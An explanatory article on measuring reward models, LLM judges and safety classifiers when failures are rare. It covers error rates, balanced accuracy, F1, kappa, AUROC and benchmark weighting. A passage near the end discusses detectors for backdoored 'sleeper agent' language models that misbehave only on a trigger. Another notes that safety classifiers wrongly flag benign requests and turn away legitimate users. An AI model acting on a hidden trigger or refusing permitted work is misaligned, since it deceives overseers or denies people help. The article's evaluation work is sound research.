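# Evaluating reward and preference models when failures are rare

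## What are reward and preference models, and how are they tested?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes the output of an AI system and returns a number meant to reflect how good that output is. Most reward models score text from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers use reward models because nobody has a formula for a helpful or safe answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they like better. Developers train the model on many of these choices, and it can then score answers no person has read.

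A reward model is often also called a preference model if it learns from choices between two outputs or is used to pick the better of two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses both names for the standard reward model, and the difference matters little.

### Learning a score from choices

Reward and preference models are trained on prompts that each come with two responses and a label showing which one was preferred. Another language model often makes that choice. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two existing collections of such pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o had chosen the preferred responses in the larger collection, which has about 270,000 pairs.

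To get from choices to scores, developers mostly rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that the chance of someone picking the first item over the second equals the first strength divided by the sum of the two. Write each strength as e raised to the power of a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes:

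P(first preferred to second) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of the first − score of the second

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. When the two scores are equal, the formula gives 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%.

To train the model, the developer adds a small final layer that outputs a single number to an existing language model, then has the model score both responses in every pair. The loss, which training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choice actually made. If the preferred response scores three points higher than the other, the loss on that pair is about 0.05. If it scores three points lower, the loss is about 3.05, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most effect on its parameters.

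The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, as Lambert points out. A single score, such as zero or −3, therefore has no built-in meaning. A reward model can rank two answers correctly even if no score on its scale marks the point where answers stop being acceptable.

Some reward models learn without pairs. An outcome reward model, which developers use mostly for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, learns from single responses labeled correct or incorrect and estimates the probability that a response ends in the right answer. A process reward model similarly scores each step of the reasoning.

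### Training, selection and flagging

Reward models are best known for their use in training language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer first trains a reward model, or picks a public one, to stand in for the people whose preferences the developer wants to satisfy. The developer then adjusts the language model step by step so that its outputs earn higher scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

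A reward model can also select among outputs without changing the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues tested this with 16 candidates per prompt. Rejection sampling also selects high-scoring answers, but uses them for further training.

Finally, developers can use scores to flag outputs. The system blocks every output on the wrong side of a threshold or sends it to a person for review. Because the scores have no natural zero point, the developer has to decide where to set the threshold. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), a small study, used a reward model whose scores ran from about −10 to +3. It counted a response as harmful if it scored below −3, because harmful responses had tended to score below −4 and harmless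 ones between −2 and +1. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold for one reward model on one set of prompts, but the same threshold may not work for others.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) instead sets the boundary between safe and unsafe responses during training. Its cost model is a reward model in which a higher score means more harm. It learns from pairs of responses and from a label marking each response as safe or unsafe. The loss includes extra terms that compare each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary. Training pushes unsafe responses to one side and safe responses to the other, so a single score can both rank and classify responses.

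### Judges and safety classifiers

Two other kinds of scorer are used for many of the same tasks. One is a judge, a language model that a developer has prompted or specially trained to grade other models' outputs. A few lines of plain English are often enough to set one up. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives two example prompts. With the first, the judge gives a single response one whole-number score from 0 to 100, based on its helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. With the second, the judge compares two responses and answers A, B or a tie.

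Judges are an alternative to reward models. Lambert reports that they tend to score lower on tests of reward models, though the gap between the best of each can be small. When Malik and colleagues tested both on the same benchmark in 2025, the best conventional reward model averaged 84.1 out of 100, the best judge 82.1, and Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, 79.5.

A safety classifier judges only whether a text is harmful. *Llama Guard* (2023) presented a language model that classifies both users' prompts and the responses to them. Other classifiers are commercial services, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, which *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) used to measure harmful outputs. The API returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 kinds of harm, plus a yes-or-no flag for each. OpenAI does not disclose the threshold it sets for turning scores into flags.

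The terms "judge", "classifier" and "reward model" describe how a system is used more than what kind of system it is. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compared the mistakes of a safety judge called Jev with those of two safety classifiers and also used Jev as the reward in reinforcement learning, so one system filled all three roles. The same testing methods therefore apply to all of them.

### Pairwise and pointwise tests

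A pairwise test gives the scorer two responses to the same prompt, one known to be better, and checks whether the better one gets the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs the scorer gets right, and guessing would get 50%. According to Razin and colleagues, reward model benchmarks mostly measure this accuracy. Malik and colleagues made the task harder by setting one good response against three bad ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25% and leaves more room for a strong reward model to score above chance.

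In a pointwise test, a scorer judges one output at a time as a failure or not. A failure is an output that is unsafe, wrong, or exploits the scoring. Deciding whether to release a particular answer requires this kind of judgment, and so does grading. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for example, a judge grades a single student's solution against a reference answer, regardless of how other students did. A pointwise test needs a calibration set, which is a collection of outputs with trusted human labels used to check the scorer's verdicts. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) call this a golden set in *Balanced Accuracy*. If the scorer produces numbers rather than verdicts, the test also needs a threshold.

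The two tests can show very different effects from the same change to a reward model. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of its language models, gives results from adding a safety term to the loss of the developers' safety reward model. Average accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that the model caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

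Collot and colleagues note that the labels in a pairwise test are balanced however common failures are, because every pair contains one winner and one loser. A pointwise test doesn't guarantee this balance, so its result can depend heavily on prevalence, the share of failures in the set of outputs.

### Counting the errors

In a pointwise test, each output is either a failure or benign, and the scorer either flags it or passes it. The tester decides what counts as flagged. For example, *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial safety service, counts a message as flagged only if the service recommends an action, such as blocking or review by a moderator. If the service only records the message, it counts as passed.

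Two possibilities for the output and two for the verdict make four cells, and the table that holds the count in each is the confusion matrix. With "positive" standing for failure, the cells are:

- true positives, failures that the scorer flags;
- false negatives, failures that it misses;
- false positives, benign cases that it flags, or false alarms;
- true negatives, benign cases that it passes.

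Real scorers can make one type of error far more often than the other. On a public test set with 267 harmful responses, *Jev-as-a-Reward* found that Jev passed 30 of them with high confidence but never flagged a benign response with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) found the opposite pattern when it tested the cost model from *Safe RLHF* on 1,000 responses. The cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* proposes a rival cost model, so its assessment of the older one calls for some caution, but the counts are useful as an exercise because every standard rate can be calculated from them.

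| Rate | Definition | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | failures ÷ all outputs | 534 / 1,000 = 53.4% |
| Sensitivity (also recall, or true positive rate) | failures flagged ÷ all failures | 534 / 534 = 100% |
| Specificity (true negative rate) | benign cases passed ÷ all benign cases | 44 / 466 = 9.4% |
| False positive rate | benign cases flagged ÷ all benign cases | 422 / 466 = 90.6% |
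| Precision | failures flagged ÷ everything flagged | 534 / 956 = 55.9% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all outputs | 578 / 1,000 = 57.8% |

Specificity and the false positive rate add up to 100%, so either can be calculated from the other. When a classifier is in use, its false positives affect ordinary users. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) gives the example of a text safety classifier that wrongly flags 10% of benign queries and so turns away millions of people with legitimate requests. According to the paper, a deployed classifier's false positive rate often has to be below 1%.

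Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually unsafe, so it doesn't count unsafe items the scorer missed. A classifier can therefore have high precision while flagging only a small part of the unsafe material, which is why *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, advises reading precision together with recall. For example, *Llama Guard* reports that, on its own test set of prompts with every threshold at 0.5, Llama Guard had a precision of 88.0% and OpenAI's Moderation API 87.4%, but their recall was 86.4% and 25.0%. Llama Guard's developers created the test set and its categories, which may favor their model.

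From here on, "positive" means failure, just as a positive medical test means that the disease was found. Many papers use the reverse. The labels for outcome reward models, for example, are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The choice changes the reported figures. Collot and colleagues show that swapping the labels swaps sensitivity and specificity, while precision becomes the share of passed outputs that are benign. With unsafe as the positive class, the cost model above has a recall of 100% and a precision of 55.9%. With safe as the positive class, the same 1,000 verdicts give a recall of 9.4% and a precision of 100%, since all 44 responses that it passed were safe. A reader who compares the precision of two safety classifiers without checking which class each paper calls positive may be comparing two different quantities.

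### Two models for the rest of the way

More than half of the responses in that test were unsafe, but failures are usually far rarer in ordinary use. The examples that follow therefore assume a system that produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures and 9,900 are benign, a failure prevalence of 1%. Two hypothetical scoring models check every output. Model A flags 20% of the failures and 1% of the benign outputs, while Model B flags 80% and 4%. The counts below can be used to calculate any of the rates above, including accuracy, which is higher for Model A.

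| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught (true positives) | 20 | 80 |
| Failures missed (false negatives) | 80 | 20 |
| False alarms (false positives) | 99 | 396 |
| Benign cases passed (true negatives) | 9,801 | 9,504 |

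## How can a model be accurate and still miss most failures?

The correct verdicts that accuracy counts come from two places: the failures that a scorer flags and the benign cases that it passes. Flagged failures make up a share of all outputs equal to prevalence times sensitivity. Passed benign cases make up a share equal to the rest of the outputs times specificity. Adding the two gives:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

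Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the proportions of failures and non-failures in the test set. When 1% of outputs are failures, specificity gets 99% of the weight.

Model A therefore has an accuracy of 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 99% = 98.2%, and Model B has an accuracy of 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 96% = 95.8%. A program that flags nothing has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%, so its accuracy is 99.0%, higher than either model's. Even if Model B caught every failure, its accuracy would rise only to 96.0%, about two points below Model A's, although Model A misses four out of five failures.

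A scorer beats the do-nothing program on accuracy only if it flags more failures than benign cases, because each flagged failure turns a wrong verdict into a right one and each false alarm does the reverse. A and B are each 20 times as likely to flag a failure as a benign case, so they beat the do-nothing program once the test set has more than one failure for every 20 benign cases, a prevalence of about 4.8%. At exactly that prevalence, all three score 95.2%. Above it B leads, and on a test set that is half failures, B scores 88% and A 59.5%. Whoever builds the test set can therefore decide which model looks more accurate by choosing the share of failures.

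*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* criticizes the overall accuracy reported in clinical studies because it depends on how many sick and healthy people researchers choose to include. That accuracy may not hold in a population where the disease is more or less common.

Accuracy can still be a reasonable measure if the weights match real conditions. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, a paper about saliva tests for coronavirus antibodies, argues that the most important task is to classify samples correctly, and that sensitivity and specificity matter only as means to that end. This works if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, which is usually not the case for safety failures. B misses 60 fewer failures than A but raises 297 more false alarms, so B is the better choice if a missed failure is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

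### Balanced accuracy and precision

Balanced accuracy weights sensitivity and specificity equally, whatever the share of failures in the test set. This reverses the order, with B at 88%, A at 59.5%, and the do-nothing program at 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Balanced accuracy weights the two classes equally, but not the two kinds of error. With 100 failures and 9,900 benign cases, one missed failure lowers it as much as 99 false alarms. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should find balanced accuracy nearly as arbitrary as plain accuracy, although in this example it happens to favor the model they would choose.

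Precision can't separate the two models at all. A flags 119 outputs, of which 20 are failures, and B flags 476, of which 80 are failures. Both have a precision of 16.8%, because B catches four times as many failures and raises four times as many false alarms. The general relation is easiest to see in odds:

flagged failures ÷ false alarms = (failures ÷ benign cases) × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

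The last ratio is 20 for both models. At 1% prevalence, the odds that a flag is correct are 1/99 × 20, or about one failure caught for every five false alarms. On a test set where half the examples are failures, the odds are 20 to 1, so both models have a precision of 95.2%. A developer who reported only that precision would be right about the test set, but users would still see about five false alarms for every failure caught. The report would also leave out that one model misses 80 failures and the other misses 20.

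### Judges that accept nearly everything

Language models used as judges can have the same lopsided error rates as Model A. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had language models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high school students. They then asked 14 language models to judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled 5,973 pieces of feedback, written by six of the models, and found about 7.5% invalid. The invalid feedback either made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

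In this paper, "positive" means valid, whereas here it means invalid, so the paper's true positive rate is our specificity and its true negative rate is our sensitivity. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but judges typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

A judge with exactly those rates would have an accuracy of 90.7% at this prevalence, lower than the 92.5% it would get by accepting everything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest sensitivity of the 14 judges, at 53.5%, and the lowest specificity, at 83.8%. By the formula, its accuracy is only 81.5%, but its balanced accuracy is 68.7%, compared with 60.5% for the judge with the typical rates. All 14 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well catch more failures, but a high accuracy figure wouldn't establish that they do.

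Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and measured success by the largest error across the six labeled models. The worst single judge was too strict by 17.6 percentage points. It put the valid share for one model at 75.2%, when the human figure was 92.8%.

A majority vote of the judges only reduced the largest error to 14.8 points. 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, often because a judge had not followed the required format, and this caused much of the error. After the researchers repaired most of these, the majority vote's largest error fell to 4.8 points. A minority veto, which counts an item as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it, reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, but the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

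The veto raised sensitivity from the majority vote's 19.2% to 30.9%, with a specificity of 95.5%, but it still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback. Its estimate of the total share of invalid feedback is close because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. At 7.5% prevalence, about 5.2% of all items are invalid ones the veto accepts, and about 4.2% are valid ones it rejects. Students would still receive the invalid comments it accepts. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges, so no way of counting votes could have caught them.

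The other remedy is a regression that estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and each model's share of valid feedback, by finding the values that best fit the verdicts while staying close to the human labels. Without human labels, its largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model, it matched the best vote. With labels for five models, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points, averaged over the six ways of leaving one model out. Because this is an average, comparing it directly with the veto's worst-case error of 2.8 points somewhat favors the regression.

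### F1, kappa and their relatives

Researchers often replace accuracy with a measure they expect to handle imbalance better, but some of the usual replacements also change with prevalence. The table shows several of them for Models A and B at 1% and 50% failures, with each model's sensitivity and false positive rate held fixed.

| Measure | A at 1% | A at 50% | B at 1% | B at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
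| Accuracy | 98.2% | 59.5% | 95.8% | 88.0% |
| Precision | 16.8% | 95.2% | 16.8% | 95.2% |
| F1 | 18.3% | 33.1% | 27.8% | 87.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 58.7% | 52.0% | 62.8% | 87.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.5% | 59.5% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Youden's J | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is always closer to the lower of the two than the ordinary average is. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives don't appear, so a scorer gets no credit for passing benign cases, and the do-nothing program gets zero. But F1 falls as failures become rarer, even when the scorer's behavior stays the same, because precision falls. B's F1 is 87% on a balanced set and 28% at 1% prevalence.

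Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with failures as the positive class and one with benign cases as the positive class, so swapping the labels doesn't change it. It still depends on prevalence, and can rise or fall as failures become rarer. A's macro-F1 is higher at 1% prevalence than at 50%, because the benign class is easy to get right when nearly every case is benign.

Cohen's kappa measures how much better two raters agree than they would by chance, given how often each uses each label. If almost all outputs are benign and the scorer passes almost all of them, agreement by chance is very high. B agrees with the true labels on 95.8% of outputs but would agree on 94.3% by chance, so its kappa is 0.27. On a set that is half failures and half benign outputs, chance agreement is always 50% and kappa equals J.

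Chance correction exposes some weak judges. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), 13 judges, including two simple text-matching rules, graded nine language models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Meta's Llama-3 8B agreed with the human graders on well over 80% of answers, but its Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure closely related to kappa, was only 59 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Some judges with more than 90% agreement gave a model an overall score more than ten points away from the human one. Thakur and colleagues used kappa in an earlier version but dropped it because of known theoretical problems.

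Collot and colleagues object to all chance-corrected agreement measures, including kappa. They argue that these measures suit two annotators of equal standing, but a judge on a calibration set is being compared with the truth, so correcting for chance is irrelevant. They also warn that such measures can fall toward zero when one class is rare, even for a scorer that does well on that class. B comes close to this, with a sensitivity of 80% and a kappa of 0.27.

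Some measures share a name with a standard metric but use a different formula. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a scorer can identify the first wrong step in each of 3,400 worked solutions to math problems, or report that there is none. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the erroneous solutions and accuracy on the correct ones. Ordinary F1 combines sensitivity with precision, while this version is closer to combining sensitivity with specificity. Accuracy on the erroneous solutions is stricter than sensitivity, because a scorer that flags a faulty solution but picks the wrong step gets no credit.

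On the grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a language model prompted to look for errors, was right on 100% of the correct solutions but only 7.7% of the erroneous ones. The harmonic mean of these two figures is 14.3%, while the simple average is 53.9%. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It was right on 4.7% of the correct solutions and 40.6% of the erroneous ones, for a harmonic mean of 8.4%. Zheng and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because it penalizes both excessive criticism and failure to find errors.

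This measure is also unaffected by the mix of cases, since each half is calculated from one class only. That matters here because the share of erroneous solutions ranges from 52% in the grade-school subset to 76% in the hardest. Model A would score 33.3% and Model B 87.3% at any prevalence.

The shared name has already caused confusion. *MPBench* (2025), a test of step-by-step reasoning over text and images, describes ProcessBench as using the F1 score of the negative class. MPBench's own measure averages that score with the F1 of the other class. This average, macro-F1, changes with prevalence, so the two benchmarks' scores wouldn't be comparable even if their questions were the same.

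### Choosing a judge to compare models

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for one specific job. A developer wants to know which of several language models breaks a rule more often, so a judge checks a sample of responses from each model, and the developer compares the shares flagged. If a model's true failure rate is x, the judge will flag:

y = sensitivity × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

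If another model's failure rate is higher by Δx, its flagged share is higher by (sensitivity − false positive rate) × Δx, or J × Δx. A judge with Model B's error rates measures a true difference of one percentage point as 0.76 points, and a judge with Model A's error rates measures it as 0.19 points. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J does.

In the main example from Collot and colleagues, two judges check 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% break a safety rule. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the benign responses, while the second catches 57% and passes 92%. Accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 are higher for the second judge, which raises fewer false alarms. Balanced accuracy is higher for the first, 81% to 75%, and Collot and colleagues call the first judge the correct choice.

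They back it with a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each has three judges with random error rates and five language models with random failure rates. The judge that ranks the five models best on a finite sample counts as the right one, and each measure then has to find it from a separate calibration set. Balanced accuracy picked the right judge 75.2% of the time, macro-F1 70.7%, accuracy 67.5% and F1 61.7%. When the chosen judge wasn't the best, the average loss in ranking accuracy was also smallest for balanced accuracy. (The main text gives 200 samples per model and 800 calibration labels, and the appendix 2,000 of each, so the exact setup is unclear.)

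This is good evidence against using accuracy to choose among arbitrary judges, but weaker evidence about rare failures. The simulation draws the models' failure rates evenly from 1% to 50%, so only about one model in 12 fails less than 5% of the time. It draws the judges' sensitivity and false positive rate evenly and independently from 0 to 100%, so half the judges are worse than guessing and only one in 100 has a false positive rate below 1%. A measure can do very well in this simulation by screening out terrible judges. Collot and colleagues also test calibration sets with as few as 0.5% failures, and balanced accuracy holds up best there, but this changes only the set used to choose the judge, not how often the compared models fail.

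The argument from J also leaves out noise. A judge shrinks the difference between two models, but false alarms add random variation to both measurements, and the developer has to see the difference through that variation. If the judge checks n responses from a model, the measured share has a variance of y(1 − y) / n. The number of responses needed to tell two models apart is therefore proportional to:

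[y₁(1 − y₁) + y₂(1 − y₂)] / (J × Δx)²

The denominator contains J squared, so a higher J helps a great deal. But the numerator grows with the shares flagged, and when failures are rare, most flags can be false alarms.

A hypothetical Judge C has a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its J is 0.499 and its balanced accuracy is 75%, both well below B's. Suppose a developer is comparing a language model that fails 1% of the time with one that fails 2% of the time, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

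| Judge | J | Shares flagged | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1.00 | 1.00% and 2.00% | 2,300 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60% and 1.10% | 5,300 |
| B | 0.76 | 4.76% and 5.52% | 13,200 |
| A | 0.19 | 1.19% and 1.38% | 55,200 |

C needs about 40% as many responses as B, even though C misses half the failures and B misses only a fifth. (If the developer instead tests a single model against a known rate of 1%, C needs about a third as many.) False alarms add roughly four percentage points to each rate measured with B, which makes the one-point difference harder to detect, while C raises almost no false alarms. For small differences, the two judges need about the same number of responses when 8% of outputs are failures, and B needs fewer above that rate.

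The same calculation changes the conclusions from the published examples. At a failure rate of 8.3%, the two judges need numbers of responses within 2% of each other to detect a small difference, so the choice between them hardly matters. If the models failed about 1% of the time, the judge with the lower balanced accuracy would need roughly a tenth fewer responses. In another example, with 20% violations, Collot and colleagues prefer a judge with a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 97.5% to one with a sensitivity of 20% and no false alarms. The judge without false alarms has a lower J (0.20 against 0.225) but higher accuracy, and it would need about a quarter fewer responses.

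Accuracy is still not a reliable general rule for choosing a judge. At 1% prevalence, A is more accurate than B but needs four times as many responses. The do-nothing program is more accurate than both, yet it can't tell any two models apart. A developer who knows roughly how common failures are can compare judges directly, without a summary measure, by putting each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate into the formula above. Collot and colleagues also advise looking at the underlying error rates as well as balanced accuracy. Their analysis and this calculation both assume that a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model it checks.

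### The argument over areas under curves

All the measures so far use a fixed threshold. When a scorer produces numbers, an evaluator can instead vary the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign case. Guessing gives 50%. For a judge that returns only yes or no, the curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area equals balanced accuracy.

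The precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 50% on a balanced set and 1% in the running example.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue for using the precision-recall curve when failures are rare. Readers of a ROC plot mistake a low false positive rate for good performance because they don't consider how many benign cases that rate applies to. In one small example, a classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 60% each. When positives fall from half the cases to a quarter, its precision drops from 60% to 33%, and its F1 from 60% to 43%. Accuracy stays at 60% because it is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, which are equal here.

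Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that AUPRC's sensitivity to prevalence is a fault if the aim is to measure the scorer itself. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on sets of 10,000 cases, with positives making up 50%, 10% or 1%. AUROC stayed the same at all three rates, but AUPRC changed drastically. They could not correct AUPRC by subtracting the baseline or dividing by it, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. AUPRC figures from test sets with different shares of failures therefore can't be compared, even after such an adjustment.

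In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly how AUROC and AUPRC differ when used to compare two scorers on the same test set. They define a mistake as a failure and a benign case that are next to each other in the scorer's ranking but in the wrong order. Correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises AUPRC more if the mistake is near the top of the ranking, among the outputs rated most suspicious. They therefore argue that the choice of metric should depend on which mistakes matter, and that class imbalance by itself is not a reason to prefer either. They found 424 papers that claim AUPRC is better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only sources that don't make the claim.

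AUPRC can also favor groups in which failures are much more common, because correcting mistakes in those groups tends to raise it most. McDermott and colleagues proved this for an extreme case, under assumptions including perfectly calibrated scores for the low-prevalence group, and saw the expected pattern in simulations. On four real datasets, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and clearer where they didn't. A developer who chose a safety scorer by AUPRC could therefore get one that had improved mostly on the kinds of request where failures were already frequent.

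They recommend AUROC when missed positives are a serious problem, as in cancer screening, and AUPRC when false positives are a serious problem and fairness between groups isn't a concern. They reason that when misses are serious, the threshold will be set low, so mistakes near the top of the ranking don't matter. This suits a screening program that can run many follow-up tests, but not a safety classifier on a popular chatbot, where a miss may be very harmful and the false positive rate still has to stay below about 1%. That limit requires a high threshold, so the performance that matters is at the low-false-positive end of the ROC curve, which has very little weight in AUROC.

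Richardson and colleagues, who defend AUROC, suggest measuring the area under only the first part of the curve, up to a false positive rate of 10%. They simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC, one much better than the other at low false positive rates. This partial area differed between them and still didn't change with prevalence.

*PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks researchers who build detectors for misaligned AI to report sensitivity at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. The idea comes from research on privacy attacks. An attack that reveals a secret about one person in 1,000 with certainty, and guesses about everyone else, is a serious threat. It can have the same AUROC as an attack that does slightly better than guessing on everyone, which is not a serious threat.

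The post critiqued a set of detectors that the AI company Anthropic built for "sleeper agents", language models trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Their AUROC ranged from about 97% to 99%. A reply to the post gave the requested figures for the main result. The detector caught 96.8% of the bad cases at a false positive rate of 5%, 89.5% at 1%, and 25.6% at 0.1%. So a detector with an AUROC close to 100% still missed about three in four bad cases at the strictest setting. If 1% of outputs were failures, precision would be about 16%, 47% and 72% at these three settings, so a developer might have good reason to want the strictest one.

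Sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate doesn't change with prevalence, because each rate is calculated from only one class. Prevalence does affect which false positive rate a developer can accept, and sensitivity measured at 5% may be useless to someone who needs 0.1%. The measure also requires many benign cases. In a test set with 1,000 of them, a false positive rate of 0.1% is one false alarm, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the most suspicious-looking benign output, and a different sample could give a very different sensitivity.

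## What does accuracy on pairs of answers leave out?

Pairwise tests seem to avoid the problems of imbalance. Every pair contains one winner and one loser, so a scorer can't do well by approving every answer. If the tester shuffles the order, a program that always picks the first response gets only about 50%.

If each pair contains one failure and one benign response, pairwise accuracy measures nearly the same thing as AUROC, except that it only compares responses to the same prompt. Neither depends on how common failures are.

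Pairing balances better and worse responses within each pair, but someone still has to choose which pairs go into the test, and most of them may have nothing to do with safety. Because the two responses in a pair share a prompt, the test also doesn't measure whether a score means the same thing across prompts.

### The mix of pairs

Accuracy over a whole set of pairs is an average over the kinds of pair in it, weighted by how many there are of each. With two kinds, the formula is:

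accuracy = share of ordinary pairs × accuracy on them + share of safety pairs × accuracy on them

This has the same form as the formula for pointwise accuracy, with the share of safety pairs in place of prevalence. Suppose that 2% of pairs turn on safety, meaning that one response is unsafe and the other isn't. In the other 98%, the better response is just clearer or more correct. Two hypothetical reward models, D and E, get these results:

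| | Ordinary pairs | Safety pairs | All pairs | Average of the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 94% | 30% | 92.7% | 62.0% |
| Model E | 92% | 95% | 92.1% | 93.5% |

Model D has the higher overall accuracy, although it prefers the unsafe response in 70% of the safety pairs, which is worse than guessing. In a set of 10,000 pairs, D makes 140 mistakes on safety pairs and 588 on ordinary pairs, while E makes 10 and 784. E is the better choice if a safety mistake is more than about 1.5 times as bad as an ordinary one. E also has the higher overall accuracy when safety pairs make up more than 3% of the set, so whoever assembles the set can again determine which model looks better.

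Averaging by category reverses the order because it gives safety half the weight, however few safety pairs there are. In this example, one safety pair counts as much as 49 ordinary ones. That may be too much or too little for a given use, but the developer can see this weighting and argue about it.

Reweighting can't make up for a lack of data, though. A set of 1,000 pairs would contain only 20 safety pairs, so the standard error of D's safety accuracy would be about ten percentage points. Half of that error carries over into the category average. A developer who wants rare failures to count therefore has to collect many more pairs that test for them than ordinary use would supply.

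### How three benchmarks weight safety

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was an early benchmark of this kind and became the most widely used. Its main part has 2,985 pairs in four sections: 358 on ordinary chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. A fifth section adds about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets. The better response must get the higher score, and a tie counts as a mistake.

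The final score averages the five sections, with half weight for the older datasets because they are noisy and lack clearly defined tasks. Safety therefore makes up 22% of the score. If every pair counted equally, safety would make up less than 4% and the older datasets about 85%.

The section scores still matter after this correction. Matter-0.1-7B and Tülu 2 13B, two language models that the benchmark tests as reward models, both had a final score of 73.4, but their safety scores were 66.3 and 78.2, respectively.

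RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality (475), precise instruction following (160), math (183), safety (450), staying on topic (495) and questions with several correct answers (102). The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Safety therefore makes up 24% of the prompts but only 17% of the score, and one prompt from the smallest domain counts nearly five times as much as one from the largest.

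These weights are large enough to reverse real results. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5, ahead of the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 at 75.3. If every prompt counted equally, the Skywork model would lead by 81.5 to 80.4. Among the 21 top models that Malik and colleagues list, it has the highest safety score, 96.9, and Gemini has the lowest, 88.1. The safety filters of commercial models may have blocked some of the requests, which could have lowered Gemini's score. Averaging by category gave safety more weight in the example of D and E, but here it gives safety less, because safety is one of the larger domains.

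A third benchmark, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), gives helpfulness and harmlessness equal weight in the overall score. It has 2,134 prompts for helpfulness and 1,021 for harmlessness, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. The researchers arranged responses from 14 language models into pairs and into lists of one winner and two to five losers. A scorer gets credit for a list only if it rates the winner above every loser. The overall score is the average of four figures, one for pairs and one for lists under each goal.

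| | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Better of two | Best of four, except on questions with several correct answers | Better of two, and best of three to six |
| Score from random guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% on pairs, 17% to 33% on lists |
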